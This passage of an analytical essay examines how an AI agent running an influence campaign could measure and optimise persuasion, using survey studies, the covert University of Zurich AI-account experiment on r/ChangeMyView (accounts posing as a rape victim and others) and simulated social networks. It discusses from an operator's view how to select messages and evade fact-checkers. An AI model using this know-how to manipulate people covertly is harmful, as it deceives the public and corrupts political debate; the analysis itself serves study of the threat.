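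Lin and colleagues found no substantial benefit from making misleading claims. This is compatible with the other result, because a model told to include more facts may make more mistakes even if the mistakes aren't what persuades people. A campaign could therefore become more persuasive by using mostly accurate arguments, which fact-checkers would have less reason to challenge.

A well-funded campaign could afford a large study. At, say, £2 per participant, a study with 77,000 people would cost £154,000. OpenAI linked the Rybar network to a plan for an influence campaign in Africa with an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000. A smaller study could still help an operator choose between a few methods.

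### What changes when people can scroll past

Participants in these experiments had agreed to hold a conversation and were paid for their time. Lin and colleagues' comparison with video adverts also uses survey results for both, so neither figure shows the effect on people who can ignore the message. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that adverts have about 100 times as much effect in a survey as in a real campaign. That ratio may not apply to conversations, but it suggests how large the gap could be.

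A method that persuades paid participants best may also do worse in the field. Suppose one chatbot moves people 10 points in a survey and another moves them only 5. A month later, 40% of each effect remains. On social media, only 1 person in 50 stays long enough for the first chatbot's dense arguments, while 1 in 10 stays for the second's shorter ones. Averaged over everyone approached, the lasting effects are

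10 × 0.4 × 1/50 = 0.08 points

and

5 × 0.4 × 1/10 = 0.20 points.

The survey would pick the first chatbot, although the second would have two and a half times the effect.

An agent could partly correct this by combining the survey's estimate of the effect per conversation with what it can observe, which is how many people reply and how long they stay. The estimate might still be wrong if people who choose to argue with a stranger about a bus tax are more stubborn, or more interested in the subject, than the people who took the survey.

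Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum gives a more direct signal of persuasion in ordinary use. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments there. A draft of their results reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate.

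An agent could learn fairly quickly from deltas, which posters award to comments that changed their minds. If one style of argument earned a delta from 10% of posters and another from 15%, the agent would need about 700 comments in each style to detect the difference. Likes and shares rarely come with an explicit statement that someone changed their mind.

But the forum attracts people who have asked for opposing arguments, and its customs encourage them to acknowledge good ones. A delta may mean only that someone conceded a detail, and it doesn't show whether the change lasted. The AI could also argue against whatever each person believed, whereas a campaign against a water rule needs people to move in one direction on one subject. The forum might have no posts about that subject for months.

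The researchers got this realism by experimenting on people without their knowledge or consent. Some AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators filed a complaint after learning of the experiment. The university issued a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish the results. The draft therefore did not go through full peer review, which makes it weaker evidence than a study that did.

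The case also shows that a covert operator who is willing to deceive people can collect more realistic data than a researcher who asks for consent, because asking changes the situation by telling participants that someone is studying them. The operator can also keep the data secret.

### Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

An agent can get as many answers from a simulated audience as its computing power allows, and it can simulate the same week with and without a campaign. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *IO Factory*. Their main tests had 10,000 simulated civilians on a social network, plus 1,000 AI operators in the runs with a campaign. Each civilian had a score from 0 to 10 for each belief, such as trust in Russia.

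A post could change a score only if a civilian encountered it. A language model then judged whether the post was relevant, which side it took and how persuasive it was. The system calculated the change as

persuasiveness × trust in the source × personal weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × confidence

Suppose a relevant post has a persuasiveness of 0.5, a civilian trusts its source at 0.4, the update rate is 0.1 and the judge's confidence is 0.8. If both weights are 1 and the post argues against the belief, the civilian's score falls by 0.016. If the researchers had set the update rate at 0.2, the same post would have lowered the score by twice as much.

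Across 13 matched pairs of runs, the campaigns moved all three beliefs in the intended direction. Compared with runs without a campaign, trust in Russia rose by 0.130 points and support for eating insects rose by 0.132. In a separate test, trust in public institutions fell by 0.336. All three results were statistically significant, but this shows only that the campaigns reliably change scores inside the simulator.

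The simulation also gives its campaign information that a real one lacks. A "manager" agent receives summaries of how far the civilians' beliefs have moved and can revise its instructions to the operators. The mining company's contractor gets no such summaries of the townspeople's beliefs. An agent that performed well with these summaries might do much worse if it could see only likes and replies.

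In *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks*, Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026) measured belief differently. They gave a language model each simulated person's profile and the posts that person had read, then asked it five questions about the campaign's claim. They asked the questions before the simulation and again during it, then compared the answers. The campaign controlled between 4% and 45% of the network's 1,000 accounts.

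| Strategy | Reach | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Introducing a new claim | Over 80% of ordinary accounts once the campaign controlled 30% of the network | Agreement rose mainly when the campaign controlled many accounts |
| Amplifying a popular claim | Usually above 80%, even with few campaign accounts | Small gains, because agreement was rising anyway |
| Replying with opposing claims | Above 90% in four of five runs with 4% of accounts | Agreement with the original claim fell instead of rising |

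The second row shows the problem with a campaign that follows a trend. The campaign had excellent reach and agreement rose, but the runs without a campaign showed that most of the rise would have happened anyway. The comparison between strategies is less reliable because each strategy was used on a different subject. Opposing replies about the war in Ukraine may have done best because of the subject, the strategy or both.

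The simulated network also had no moderation or recommendation system, and users saw posts only from accounts they followed. On a real platform, replying to popular posts might attract moderators as well as readers. Buitrago López and colleagues leave calibrating the simulation more closely against real data to future work.

Neither team tested whether its simulated changes in belief match those of real people. Olejnik and colleagues say that their figures don't estimate real persuasion. Their simulator depends on an update rule that they chose, while Buitrago López and colleagues rely on a language model's prediction of what a person would think. The model might reproduce common arguments well and still fail to predict which ones would persuade a real person.

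A simulated audience can guide an operator only if it ranks messages roughly as real people would. El and Zou's experiment offers a little evidence that this is possible, since people preferred the trained model's product descriptions about as often as the simulated audience did. But a simulation can imitate a choice between two descriptions much more easily than a lasting change of political opinion.
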